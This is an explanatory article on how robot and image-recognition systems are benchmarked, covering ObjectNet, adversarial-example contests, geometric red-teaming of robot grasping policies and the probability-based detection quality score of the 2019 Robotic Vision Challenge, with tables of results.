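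Even so, Borji agrees that the networks do badly. He estimates that if cropping added 30 points to the best published scores, those scores would still be at least 15 points below the ImageNet level. Some of the remaining gap comes from the photographs and their labels. He found wrong labels, socks and shovels half covered by the hands holding them, and a tennis racket that people could hardly recognise. He did not count these cases, so their share of the errors is unknown.

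Neither figure quite measures how well a robot would do. The scores on crops are too optimistic, because a robot has no person to draw a box around the banana. But a robot also doesn't have to describe a whole kitchen counter with one word, as the networks did in the original test. Borji suggested running object detectors on the photographs and scoring them with mAP, which would come closer to a robot's task.

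### Later scores and a public contest

Scores on ObjectNet rose quickly after 2019. An archived leaderboard, *Zero-Shot Transfer Image Classification on ObjectNet*, lists LiT-tuning at 81.1% in November 2021 and a much larger model, LiT-22B, at 87.6% in February 2023. EVA-CLIP-18B, from February 2024, scored 82.2%. In 2019, Barbu and colleagues had seen no sign that the gap to ImageNet was closing. They expected more training data to help less and less, and thought the next big improvement might need new network designs that deal with rotation, viewpoint and background directly.

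These models learn from very large collections of captioned web pictures. In a test, they receive the class names as text and choose the one that best fits each picture, without training on the test's own photographs. The comparison with ResNet-152's 29% is loose because teams can differ in which classes they count and how they crop the pictures. But a rise of this size suggests that the failure on overturned chairs came largely from narrow training data, and that more varied pictures and bigger models fixed much of it.

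One reason for doubt is that the photographs have been online since 2019, so a training set gathered from the web could contain some of them. The red border helps keep them out only if someone looks for it. Scores are also closer than before to human accuracy, which is about 95%, so ObjectNet is no longer the severe test it was. In this form, it never tested open-set conditions, because the right answer was always on the list of names.

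IBM (2020) announced a public contest using ObjectNet images, to start on 14 December 2020. Entrants received only the list of classes, with no training pictures. They could not see the test pictures, even without labels, so each team packed its trained model into a software container for the organisers to run. IBM planned to name the winners in June 2021 at CVPR, a large computer vision conference.

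It is unclear who won, or whether the organisers named a winner. Two tables on HyperAI, a website that collects benchmark results, look like parts of the leaderboard. In *Object Recognition On Objectnet Imagenet 397*, a baseline model scores 30.64% and the only other entry scores 13.31%. In *Object Recognition On Objectnet All Classes 198*, the baseline scores 11.0% and the other entry 8.21%. The tables are probably incomplete, but if they list every entry, nobody beat the baseline. Either way, the progress on ObjectNet is visible in papers rather than in the contest.

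### Attackers against defenders in 2017

ObjectNet's software chose rotations without regard to any model's answers, whereas an attacker starts from a model, or a good guess at one, and looks for an image that the model will get wrong. Researchers who propose a defence usually test it against attacks they know, and a new attack may soon break it. For this reason, Google Brain organised a contest at NIPS 2017, a large machine-learning conference, in which attackers and defenders had a motive to beat each other. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*.

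Teams submitted programs to one track for defences and two for attacks. An attack program altered a photograph, and a defence program had to label the altered copy correctly. The first attack track counted any wrong label as a success, while the second required a particular wrong label. The organisers collected 5,000 new photographs of ImageNet classes and kept them secret until the contest ended. An attack could change each colour value by at most 4, 8, 12 or 16 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, and the organisers' software cut back any larger change.

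The simplest attack in use at the time, the fast gradient sign method, shows how such small changes can do damage:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

Here *x* is the photograph as a list of colour values, *y* is its correct label and *J* is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient of *J* shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase *J*. The attack changes every value in the direction that increases *J*, by the maximum allowed amount, ε. Each change is inconspicuous, but hundreds of thousands of them together push the network towards a wrong answer.

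This calculation requires access to the network, but the attackers in 2017 could neither see the defences nor try images on them. They relied on the fact that an image that fools one network often fools others. TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won all three tracks. In the track where any wrong label counted, it attacked eight known networks at once. Its program changed the image in ten small steps instead of one large one, and each step kept some of the direction of earlier steps, which stopped the attack from fitting the quirks of the known networks too closely.

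TSAIL's defence was a second network that estimated the added noise and subtracted it before classification. The network learned to clean pictures so that the classifier's internal response to them matched its response to the originals without the added noise. The team trained it on 14 kinds of attack, according to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017).

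The organisers received 107 defences and 156 attacks. A defence's score was its average accuracy over all *N* photographs and all attacks in the set *A* that ran without crashing:

$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \big[\, d(a(I_k)) = y_k \,\big]$$

The bracket is 1 if defence *d* gives photograph *I_k* its correct label *y_k* after attack *a*, and 0 otherwise. After the contest, Kurakin and colleagues also calculated each defence's lowest accuracy against any single attack.

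| Defence | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy against worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Anil Thomas | 3 | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| erko | 4 | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| Stanford & Suns | 5 | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Best baseline | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The winner, TSAIL, labelled 95% of the images correctly on average but only 12% under its worst attack. The published totals imply that 145 attacks counted, so failing against that one lowered its average by only about 0.6 points. Rafael Moraes, who placed 24th, would have won if entries had been ranked by worst-case accuracy. That measure is the one that matters against a real attacker, who will use whichever attack works.

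Averaging also made the attacks look stronger than they were. The best attack fooled the defences 78% of the time, even though the best defences were right more than 90% of the time. Both figures are possible because each side's average includes many weak opponents. The baseline's 1.9% is simpler to explain, because its developers report in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) that they made the model public after the first round, which let other teams compute attacks on it directly.

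The defences also soon proved vulnerable to a newer attack. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) tested the attack on three top defences from the contest and three baseline models. The attack succeeded 73.0% of the time, compared with 66.4% for TSAIL's winning attack. The next year's contest, described in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), let attack programs test a limited number of images on the model they were attacking, so defences were less protected by secrecy.

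An attacker could rarely edit the individual pixel values in a household robot's camera images. They would usually have to put something in front of the camera, where distance, angle and lighting alter the pattern before it reaches the software. The 2017 results are therefore evidence about how classifiers work, and only indirectly about robots in homes.

### Bird, bicycle or no answer

The limit on changes made the 2017 contest easy to run, because a slightly altered photograph keeps its label, but attackers outside a contest have no such limit. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), Brown, Carlini and colleagues proposed a contest that would accept any image. They chose the simplest task they could find, in which a defence had to say whether a picture showed a bird or a bicycle. Brown and Olsson announced the contest in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*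 (2018) and suggested that attackers could photograph real birds, render them with 3D software, paste pictures together or use a generative model.

A defence could also abstain from answering, even on every image an attacker sent. To rule out programs that always abstain, the organisers required each defence to answer at least 80% of a hidden set of ordinary photographs and get all of those answers right. A model typically abstains when its confidence is below some cut-off. A higher cut-off prevents more mistakes but leaves more ordinary photographs unanswered, so the 80% rule limits how high a team can set it.

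One confident mistake was enough to break a defence. At least three people judged each attacking image, and the image counted only if all of them were certain whether it showed a bird or a bicycle. The bird or bicycle had to be real, completely visible and large enough to fill at least half of the picture. Attackers received the defence's full code and trained model, and could submit up to ten images a day. A team that broke a defence would win a small prize. Half of the prize money would go to the first defence that survived for 90 days.

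Before the main contest could start, Brown and colleagues wanted proof that a defence could withstand three fixed attacks. They warned that success in this warm-up might mean little, and gave an example of a defence that would withstand two of the attacks without making the network any better at telling birds from bicycles. It adds a little random noise to each picture and reports the network's confidence as exactly 0 or 1. One attack searches along the border between "bird" and "bicycle" answers, which the noise keeps shifting. Another makes tiny changes to the picture and measures how the confidence changes, but a confidence of exactly 0 or 1 usually stays the same. The third attack tries many rotations and shifts of the picture, and it still works against this defence.

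The *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* project page lists the warm-up results, for which a model could leave a fifth of the images unanswered. An ordinary network trained on ImageNet correctly classified all the clean images, but only 1.6% and 4.0% of those from the two attacks that alter colour values. An entry from January 2019 reached at least 95% on all three attacks. In December 2019, an entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato scored 100% on the clean images and all three attacks.

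The organisers wrote that they were checking this entry and preparing the full contest. That note dates from April 2020, according to a copy of the page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The code had not changed since September 2020 when the listing *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples* was updated in December 2025. The two-sided contest apparently never opened, so no defence could win the main prize. A perfect score on three attacks known in advance is much weaker evidence of robustness than surviving 90 days of attempts by people who can read the code.

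The abstention rule comes close to what a home robot needs. A robot that is unsure whether it is holding a plate or a laptop can ask its owner, and the 80% rule limits how often it may ask about ordinary things. But the contest could not have detected the mistake that worried Sünderhauf, because every valid image showed a bird or a bicycle. A defence could have confidently labelled a laptop "bird" without breaking any rule.

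### Automated search for object shapes

Human attackers are slow and need a reason to take part. Researchers have begun to automate attacks on robots. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gradually changes an object's shape until a robot arm can no longer handle it. The method needs no access to the inner workings of the policy, the software that turns sensor data into the arm's movements.

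The search starts from a 3D model of an object that the policy handles well. A person, or the vision-language model ChatGPT-4o, selects some points on the surface to move and others to hold in place. The program moves the chosen points by random amounts and bends the rest of the surface smoothly to follow. It then lets the policy try each new shape many times in a physics simulator, from different starting positions. It keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates, changes a random selection of their points again, and repeats the process. In symbols, it looks for

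$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{J}\big(\pi, D_\theta(M)\big)$$

where *M* is the original object, *D_θ* the deformation that results from moving the points by *θ*, π the policy and *J* its success rate. The search considers only deformations that leave a physically plausible object.

Goel and colleagues applied this to three tasks: inserting a plug, opening drawers and grasping. For grasping, they used 22 common objects, including a mustard bottle and a screwdriver, and Contact-GraspNet, a published program that uses an object's visible surface to work out where to grip it. With points selected by ChatGPT-4o, the search reduced grasping success by an average of 76.3% relative to the original objects. When they limited the average distance the points could move, the reduction was still 58.3%. On drawers, points selected by a person reduced success by 98.9%, compared with 61.9% for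 points selected by ChatGPT-4o.

They then 3D-printed four of the shapes and tested them on real arms, with 40 attempts per plug and 20 per grasped object.

| Object | Original shape | Altered shape | Altered shape, after retraining on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug, first altered shape | 90% | 22.5% | 90% |
| Plug, second altered shape | 90% | 55% | 82.5% |
| Mustard bottle | 80% | 30% | not tested |
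| Screwdriver | 90% | 35% | not tested |

The failures in the simulator carried over to real objects, at least in these four cases. Not all of them were failures of perception. The plug policy on the real arm used the positions of the parts rather than images, and the altered plug twisted in the gripper when it touched the socket. The grasping program had to interpret the object's shape, and it chose a bad grip for the screwdriver. The mustard bottle slipped, perhaps because the program chose a poor grip or because the bottle's shape was harder to hold. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds failures without explaining them.

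Retraining on an altered shape worked well for that shape. In simulation, success on the original plug fell from 96% to 87.5% after retraining on the first altered shape, although Goel and colleagues say retraining did not harm performance on the original. The main results also cover only the shapes used in retraining. The obvious next test is a new search against the retrained policy, which might find other shapes that are just as bad.

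The policy would have mostly worked on a fixed set of 22 objects. Because someone chose those objects before the policy existed, testing on them could not have shown how small a change is enough to break it. Researchers can also run a new search after every retraining, while a team that has corrected its failures on a fixed set learns little from running it again. Goel and colleagues mention other researchers' searches, such as RoboMD, which learns by trial and error which changes to a scene make a policy fail, and work that varies the wording of the robot's instructions.

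The altered shapes are adversarial inputs, so the success rates on them do not predict how often a robot will fail in a kitchen. But one comparison suggests that such failures are not rare. When Goel and colleagues moved the points selected by ChatGPT-4o at random, without the step-by-step search, the resulting shapes still cut grasping success by 65.1%. If random changes reduce success almost as much as a deliberate search, ordinary differences between brands of bottle might also cause grasps to fail. Testing the same program on twenty real mustard bottles would test this more directly.

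A search of this kind is also hard to turn into a contest, because it finds different difficult shapes for each policy, so the success rates are not comparable. The organisers of the 2017 contest solved the same problem by running every attack against every defence. Robot contests could similarly pool the shapes found against all the entries, test each entry on the whole pool, and report its worst result beside its average.

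## The 2019 Robotic Vision Challenge and its score for uncertainty

The 2019 Robotic Vision Challenge asked entrants to find household objects in video from simulated homes and to state how uncertain they were of each object's label and position. The robot contests up to 2017 had scored neither kind of uncertainty. The Australian Centre for Robotic Vision (ACRV) built the contest with help from a $72,000 Google research award. ACRV's host university, QUT, announced it in February 2019 with a prize of 5,000 Australian dollars. Sünderhauf said at the time that he hoped it would lead to methods that "know when they don't know".

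Detectors already attached a confidence value to each label, but they gave no measure of uncertainty about position. A pixel was either inside the box or outside it. QUT's *Reliability in Deep Machine Learning and Uncertainty for Object Detection* describes the aim as treating a neural network like any other sensor. Suppose a detector and a depth camera both estimate where the left edge of a cup is. The standard way to combine the estimates is to weight each by one divided by its variance, which is roughly the square of its typical error. If the detector is usually about 10 pixels off and the depth camera 5, the detector should get 20% of the weight. If the detector's reported error is only 2 pixels, it gets 86%. If the reported error is zero, the robot ignores the depth camera.

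### Simulated homes

Skinner and colleagues bought furnished interiors from Evermotion, which sells 3D models, and rendered them with Unreal Engine 4, a program for making video games. One big advantage was exact ground truth, because the simulator records which object every pixel belongs to. A person would have to outline the objects in each frame by hand, and might miss some. In a photograph full of books, people may label only some of them, and a detector that correctly finds one of the others is given a false positive. COCO, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, sometimes marks a whole group of objects as one crowd, while the simulator labels every book separately.

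These labels are more complete than a fair test needs, because the simulator labels an object even if only one pixel of it is visible. The scoring program therefore ignores objects that are less than 10 pixels wide or high, or that cover fewer than 100 pixels. It removes them only after it has matched detections to objects, so a team does not get a false positive if its software detects one of them.

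Simulation also let the organisers vary the conditions separately. They recorded each test home by day and by night and from three camera heights, which represent service robots of different sizes. The furniture was the same by day and by night, so a difference in a team's results between the two should mostly come from the light, though the robot's route may also have differed. The score used to rank the teams combines all the recordings, so it doesn't show such differences.

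A simulated agent carries the camera and visits one randomly chosen object from each class on the contest's list, in random order. At each object, the camera moves straight towards it as far as it can without hitting anything, then returns to the agent. Skinner and colleagues compare this to a camera on a robot arm taking a closer look. The close-ups give a detector a fair chance of finding forks and phones, which may cover only a few pixels from across the room. They also produce the frames in which a bed or table is too close to fit in view. The organisers kept footage of the agent stuck against a wall or in a corner, because a detector on a real robot has to cope with such views.

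Entrants received finished recordings, so a detector's mistakes could not affect the robot's path. Entrants could combine evidence from several frames but could not request another view.

A detector trained on photographs faces a distribution shift when it processes any rendered room, so some of the errors in the contest may come from the rendering. Skinner and colleagues do not test whether a ranking from the simulated homes would hold in real ones.

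### No training set

The organisers supplied no training set because they wanted systems that work on new data rather than ones fitted to this contest. Teams could train on any data they liked. To make this practical, Skinner and colleagues took all 30 object classes from COCO, including forks, bananas, beds, toilets and people.

Teams could see the correct answers for a validation set, which shares no homes or 3D models with the test set. They could use it to check their software, but not to learn what the test objects, such as chairs, look like. *Evaluation code for the ACRV Robotic Vision Challenge 1* is public, so teams could also calculate their own scores on the validation scenes. Researchers can use another set, called test-dev, to test a detector outside the official rounds.

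| | Validation | Test | Test-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Camera heights | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Video sequences | 4 | 18 | 18 |
| Images | 21,491 | 56,513 | 123,704 |
| Labelled objects | 56,578 | 187,487 | 552,611 |
| Objects per image | 2.63 | 3.31 | 4.46 |
| Images with no listed object | 17% | 19% | 17% |

The 40 sequences contain 201,708 images and 796,676 labelled objects. The homes in the table add up to seven, although someone signing as "David H." counted eight in a comment on the ACRV page about its challenges. Nearly one in five test images contains no object from the list, so any box a detector reports in those images is a false positive.

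The organisers also wanted the contest to reflect open-set conditions, and a furnished home contains plenty of things that are not among the 30 classes. Skinner and colleagues do not say how many such objects their scenes contain. The organisers did not control the training data, so they could not control which objects were unknown to a detector. For example, COCO's 80 classes include vases, which the contest's list does not. A detector trained on all 80 classes would have learned from many labelled vases, unlike one trained only on the contest's 30.

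Dimity Miller and colleagues at the same centre tested unknown objects more directly. According to QUT's summary, they compared a set of unknown objects that resembled the known classes with a set that did not. The 2019 contest did not separate its results in this way, so a team's score does not show how its software handled unknown objects.

Sünderhauf planned the challenge as an annual competition. Four teams presented their methods at the first round, which was part of CVPR in June 2019. China Daily reported later that year that 18 teams had made 111 submissions. A second round followed at a robotics conference in Macao in November. The next summer, Hall (2020) invited entries in *ECCV 2020* for a third round, which had three participants. ACRV also runs an evaluation server with no closing date for the test-dev set, and its ranking showed a single entry in January 2026. The shortage of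 entrants that Corke and colleagues feared for robotics seems to have affected this contest too, even though it required no robot.

### Boxes with uncertain corners

Probability-based detection quality (PDQ), the challenge's score, requires more information about each object than an ordinary detector supplies. According to *submission loader*, the part of the scoring code that reads entries, each detection includes a probability for every class, the coordinates of a box and two covariance matrices, one for the box's top-left corner and one for its bottom-right corner. Each matrix describes how far its corner may be off horizontally and vertically, and whether the two errors tend to occur together. To enter an ordinary box, a team fills both matrices with zeros.

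The comment on the ACRV page recalls that the original name for these was "fuzzy boxes". The scoring program treats each corner as a normal distribution (a bell curve) around the stated position. A pixel is inside the box if the top-left corner lies above it and to its left, and the bottom-right corner lies below it and to its right. Hall and colleagues therefore multiply two probabilities to find out how likely it is that the box contains the pixel at column *u′* and row *v′*:

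$$P(u',v') = \int_0^{v'}\!\!\int_0^{u'} \mathcal{N}_0(u,v)\,du\,dv \;\cdot\; \int_{v'}^{H}\!\!\int_{u'}^{W} \mathcal{N}_1(u,v)\,du\,dv$$

Here 𝒩₀ and 𝒩₁ are the distributions of the top-left and bottom-right corners, and *H* and *W* are the height and width of the image. Suppose a detector places the left edge of a box at column 100, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. If the other edges are far away, a pixel in column 100 has a 50% chance of being inside the box. The chance is about 98% in column 110 and 2% in column 90. Submitting a probability for each pixel instead would have taken far too much memory for 200,000 images.

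### Spatial quality

PDQ compares these probabilities with the object's true outline. It uses two losses, which are numbers that grow as the detection gets worse:

$$L_{FG} = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{x \in G} \log P(x), \qquad L_{BG} = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{x \in D \setminus B} \log\big(1 - P(x)\big)$$

*G* is the set of pixels that belong to the object, and |*G*| is their number. *D* is the set of pixels that the detection gives a nonzero probability of being inside the box, and *B* is the smallest box that fits around the object. The foreground loss *L_FG* is high if the detection gives low probabilities to parts of the object. The background loss *L_BG* is high if the detection gives high probabilities to pixels outside *B*. Pixels inside *B* that are not part of the object, such as the gaps between a chair's legs, count toward neither loss, because even an exact box must include them.

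The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. An object pixel with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.7 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. A probability of zero would make the loss infinite, so when Hall and colleagues score an ordinary box, they assume a probability of 10⁻¹⁴ for every pixel outside it. Each object pixel that the box leaves out therefore adds about 32.

Spatial quality combines the two losses into a number between 0 and 1:

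$$Q_S = \exp\big(-(L_{FG} + L_{BG})\big)$$

Suppose an object is a square of 500 by 500 pixels, and an ordinary box of the same size is 50 pixels too far to the right. The box misses a tenth of the object, so the foreground loss is about 3.2. It also covers a strip of background of the same size, so the background loss is also about 3.2. The spatial quality is exp(−6.4), or about 0.002. Under mAP, the same box is correct at seven of the ten overlap thresholds.

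Hall and colleagues ran this test with shifted boxes and different amounts of stated uncertainty. At a variance of 1,000 (a standard deviation of about 32 pixels), PDQ fell about as slowly as mAP when they moved the box, so a detector can be wrong by 50 pixels without losing most of its score if it reports an error of about this size. But stating a large error for every box does not help, because the score of a perfectly placed box falls as its stated variance rises. In one photograph, a nearly perfect box around a laptop had a spatial quality of only 65% because the detector stated a large uncertainty for the box's right edge. A less accurate box around a person in the same photograph, with a more reasonable estimate of its error, reached 87.5%.

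Using the outline also reveals errors that don't show up when only boxes are compared. Hall and colleagues give an example of a detection that covers only 16% of an aeroplane's pixels. Its box overlaps the plane's box enough to count as correct at the usual threshold of 0.5, but the match scores less than 0.00001 under PDQ.

### From one match to the final score

The label quality *Q_L* is the probability that the detector assigned to the object's true class, even if another class got a higher probability. If a detector assigns a cup 70% probability of being a bowl and 30% of being a cup, the label quality is 0.3 and the box can still match the cup. Most contests would count this detection as two errors.

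The score for a match is the geometric mean of the two qualities:

$$q = \sqrt{Q_S \cdot Q_L}$$

A match's score is the geometric mean of its spatial quality and its label quality. With a spatial quality of 0.45 and a label quality of 0.60, the score is √0.27, or about 0.52. If either quality is zero, the score is zero, so even a match with a perfect label scores zero if its spatial quality is zero.

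The scoring program calculates *q* for every pair of a detection and an object in the image. It then uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assigning items to one another, to find the set of pairs with the highest total. No detection or object can be in more than one pair. Suppose detection A would score 0.6 on the first of two cups and 0.5 on the second, while detection B would score 0.5 on the first and 0 on the second. The Hungarian algorithm matches A to the second cup and B to the first, for a total of 1.0. Taking the highest-scoring pair first would match A to the first cup and leave B only the second, for a total of 0.6.

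A detection without a match is a false positive, and an object without one is missed. Over all the images, PDQ is the sum of the match scores divided by the number of matches, false positives and missed objects:

$$PDQ = \frac{\sum_i q_i}{N_{\text{match}} + N_{FP} + N_{\text{missed}}}$$

If a detector has 60 matches that score 0.52 each, 20 false positives and 40 missed objects, its PDQ is 31.2/120, or 0.26. Even if all 60 matches were perfect, it would score only 0.5. Removing the 20 false positives would raise the score from 0.26 to 0.31, and finding the 40 missed objects at the same quality would instead raise it to 0.43.

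The formula also determines when a doubtful box is worth reporting. If the box hits one of the missed objects at the usual quality, it adds 0.52 to the sum and leaves the divisor unchanged, because one more match replaces one missed object. If it hits nothing, the divisor grows by one and the score falls, whereas such a guess would not lower the score under mAP. In this example, reporting the box raises the expected score only if its chance of hitting a missed object is better than about one in three.

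PDQ penalises all false positives equally, so it penalises the mistake that worried Sünderhauf but not the overconfidence behind it. A detector that labels an unlisted vase "bottle" loses as much at 40% confidence as at 99%.

The intermediate results are also useful because they show how a team reached its score. In an early version of the leaderboard reported by Skinner and colleagues, one entry had the best average match score of the four listed, 0.499, but it had found only 17% of the objects, and its PDQ was 0.082. The leader at the time had a slightly lower average, 0.482, but had found 33% of the objects and reached a PDQ of 0.141.

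### The designers' tests of the score

Hall and colleagues first tested whether PDQ rewards a detector for reporting its position error accurately. They ran a simulated detector on the 5,000 photographs in COCO's validation set. It moved the corners of each object's true box by random amounts with a known variance, then reported a variance that could be right or wrong. It always gave the correct label with a probability of 1. They repeated the experiment 20 times. For each true variance, the simulated detector scored best when it reported exactly that variance.

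This is good evidence that the spatial part of PDQ works as intended, although the test was favourable. The simulated errors followed the same bell curve that the box format assumes and had the same size for every object. A real detector may place three edges of a person's box exactly but misplace the fourth, cutting off an outstretched arm.

The test of the label part was simpler. It used one object and one perfectly placed box, and varied the probability assigned to the correct class. PDQ rose with that probability, while mAP stayed the same as long as the correct class ranked first. The test included no wrong labels, so it cannot show that a calibrated probability scores higher than an exaggerated one.

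### Real detectors on 5,000 photographs

Hall and colleagues then scored real detectors on the same photographs. SSD-300, YOLOv3 and three versions of Faster R-CNN were conventional detectors, which draw boxes with sharp edges. Two others estimated their own position errors.

One of these was MC-Dropout SSD, a variant of SSD-300 that processes each picture 20 times and switches off random parts of the network each time. The more the 20 results differ in where they place an object, the larger the stated uncertainty. The other was a modified version of the best Faster R-CNN, which required no new training. Such a detector normally proposes many overlapping boxes for an object and discards all but the one with the highest confidence. Hall and colleagues grouped the surviving box with the discarded boxes that closely overlapped it, and used the spread of their corners as the uncertainty.

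These are the results when the detectors reported only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5:

| Detector | mAP | PDQ | Spatial quality | Label quality | False positives | Missed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, modified | 35.5% | 28.4% | 45.0% | 90.7% | 10,016 | 13,347 |
| MC-Dropout SSD | 15.8% | 12.8% | 39.9% | 74.0% | 2,165 | 26,271 |
| Faster R-CNN, best conventional | 37.4% | 11.9% | 17.6% | 88.2% | 20,444 | 12,258 |
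| YOLOv3 | 29.7% | 5.7% | 6.2% | 95.8% | 7,728 | 19,391 |
| SSD-300 | 15.0% | 3.9% | 9.7% | 80.2% | 4,746 | 27,782 |

With this cut-off and a lower one of 0.05, the spatial quality of the conventional detectors ranged from 5.1% to 17.6%. Hall and colleagues conclude that these detectors are overconfident about position. This overconfidence comes partly from the format, because an ordinary box includes no measure of uncertainty and PDQ treats it as completely certain. The low figures mean the boxes are rarely exact enough to justify that certainty.

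The modified Faster R-CNN's results support their view that better estimates of uncertainty are the most promising way to raise the score. It started from the same network as the best conventional detector and had a slightly lower mAP, but its PDQ was more than twice as high. Most of the gain came from better match scores, which averaged 56.7% instead of 27.9%. Those match scores alone would have raised the conventional detector's PDQ to about 24%. Most of the remaining gain came from having about half as many false positives.

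Uncertainty estimates can affect a detector's score more than the accuracy of its boxes. In a photograph of a person with an umbrella, neither SSD-300 nor MC-Dropout SSD drew tight boxes. SSD-300's boxes looked a little better, but their best spatial quality was only 3.8%, compared with 62.7% for MC-Dropout SSD, which had assigned uncertainty where its boxes were wrong.

YOLOv3 had the highest label quality and the lowest spatial quality. Hall and colleagues suggest that it can be trusted more than the other detectors to identify objects, but less to locate them. The claim about location is well supported. The claim about identification is less certain because label quality is averaged only over matches. A detector can raise its score by being very confident about everything, since the resulting mistakes are left out of the average.

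Few datasets have exact outlines for every object, so Hall and colleagues repeated the evaluation with the true boxes instead. PDQ fell by an average of 1.1 percentage points, and they consider it suitable for datasets without outlines. The drop was larger for some detectors. The best conventional Faster R-CNN fell from 11.9% to 8.0%, losing a third of its score, while the modified version fell only from 28.4% to 27.0%. The order of the detectors in the table stayed the same.

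PDQ is also very sensitive to the confidence cut-off. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.05 slightly raised the mAP of the best conventional Faster R-CNN, because the detector found more objects. But it also added many false positives, which cut the detector's PDQ from 11.9% to 4.4%. At the lower cut-off, MC-Dropout SSD produced 461,074 false positives, and its PDQ fell from 12.8% to 1.3%. Teams in a contest scored by PDQ therefore have to choose their cut-off carefully.

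Hall and colleagues recommend using PDQ alongside mAP. The two middle rows of the ranking show why one score is not enough. MC-Dropout SSD has a slightly higher PDQ than the best conventional Faster R-CNN, with about a tenth of the false positives and much better estimates of its own errors. But it misses 71% of the objects, while Faster R-CNN misses 33%. A robot that used MC-Dropout SSD to clear a table would seldom reach for something that isn't there, but it would miss most of the dishes.

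## How the leading entries to the 2019 challenge earned their scores

The winner of the first round, in June 2019, reached a PDQ of 22.56%. Corke and colleagues published the results of the top four teams together with the components of each score:

| Place | PDQ | Average match score | Spatial quality | Label quality | Matches | False positives | Missed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
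| 1 | 22.56% | 0.60 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 152,967 | 113,620 | 143,400 |
| 2 | 21.43% | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 125,332 | 90,853 | 171,035 |
| 3 | 20.01% | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 118,678 | 91,735 | 177,689 |
| 4 | 14.65% | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 87,438 | 48,327 | 208,929 |

Matches and missed objects add up to 296,367 in every row. The winner missed 48% of these objects and the fourth team missed 70%. On average, the winner's matches were worse than those of the next two teams, but it found about 27,600 more objects than the runner-up.

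The four entries on the early leaderboard in March had label qualities between 0.74 and 0.86. The later rise to 0.99 and 1.00 came from a change in how teams reported labels. Harakeh and Waslander (2021) point out in *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors* that the top two teams both replaced the detector's class probabilities with 1 for the likeliest class and 0 for the rest. If such a label is wrong, the true class has a probability of zero, so the match score is also zero, and the scoring program records a false positive and a missed object instead of a match. For example, a cup that the detector found but called a bowl counts as missed. Only correctly labelled objects remain among the matches, so their average label quality is bound to be close to 1 even if the detector mislabels many other objects.

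### From an ordinary detector to second place

The runners-up, Ammirato and Berg, describe their entry in *A Mask-RCNN Baseline for Probabilistic Object Detection* (2019). They started with Mask R-CNN, a widely used detector that someone else had already trained on COCO's photographs. It had an mAP of 42.2% on COCO's 80 classes. After they removed the 50 classes that the contest did not use, its mAP on one of the organisers' validation scenes was 12.09%.

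To prepare the detector for rendered rooms, it was trained further on 173,250 pictures of other simulated homes, which were less realistic than the contest's but included 25 of its 30 classes. The brightness and contrast of the training pictures were also varied, partly because of the night scenes. These measures raised mAP to 14.08% but lowered PDQ from 7.2% to 5.73%, mostly because the detector produced more false positives.

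Ammirato and Berg then left the detector alone and edited its output:

- They discarded every box with a confidence below 0.5.
- They set the confidence of all remaining boxes to 1.0.
- They made each box 10% narrower and 10% lower.
- They stated a variance for each corner that was a fixed percentage of the box's width and height. At 30%, a box 100 pixels wide and 50 high gets variances of 30 and 15, or standard deviations of about 5.5 and 3.9 pixels.

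They measured the effect of three of these changes on the validation scene:

| Change | PDQ before | PDQ after |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding boxes below 0.5 | 5.73% | 15.79% |
| Stating a variance of 20% of box size instead of none | 6.51% | 16.36% |
| Shrinking boxes by 10% | 16.36% | 18.11% |

The gains from the cut-off and the variance cannot be added together, because the team tested each with the other already in place. All these tests used confidences of 1.0. Ammirato and Berg report that setting the confidences to 1.0 led to the highest PDQ, but they give no separate figure for its effect.

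The cut-off reduced false positives from 41,771 to 2,875 but also removed 2,568 matches. Its exact value mattered little, since PDQ stayed between 15.2% and 15.8% for every cut-off from 0.4 to 0.7. The variance rule more than doubled the score without using any information about the picture. Even using the same variance of 7.5 for every box, a standard deviation of under 3 pixels, gave a PDQ of 15.79%. PDQ was more sensitive to the amount of shrinking, and dropped to 14.72% at 20%.

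The team also restored some pairs of discarded boxes that overlapped heavily, on the theory that the detector had located a real object but not clearly identified its class. At least one box in such a pair is almost certainly a false positive. But a match adds more to PDQ than a false positive subtracts, so keeping both is worthwhile if one is likely to be right. The gain was small, and Ammirato and Berg doubted that it justified the computing time.

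For the final entry, the team added the validation scenes to the training data and raised the variance to 30% of box size. The entry scored 21.43% in the hidden test homes, so rules tuned on a single scene also worked elsewhere. The team acknowledged that setting every confidence to 1.0 "seems to not be in the spirit of PDQ", because the values then mean even less than the detector's original ones. They hoped that later teams would need a better way of expressing confidence to beat them.

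### Why claiming certainty pays

The winner's average spatial quality was 0.45. If a box of that quality surrounds a cup, and the detector labels it "cup" with a probability of 0.60, the match scores √(0.45 × 0.60), or 0.52. Raising the label probability to 1.0 would increase the score to √0.45, or 0.67.

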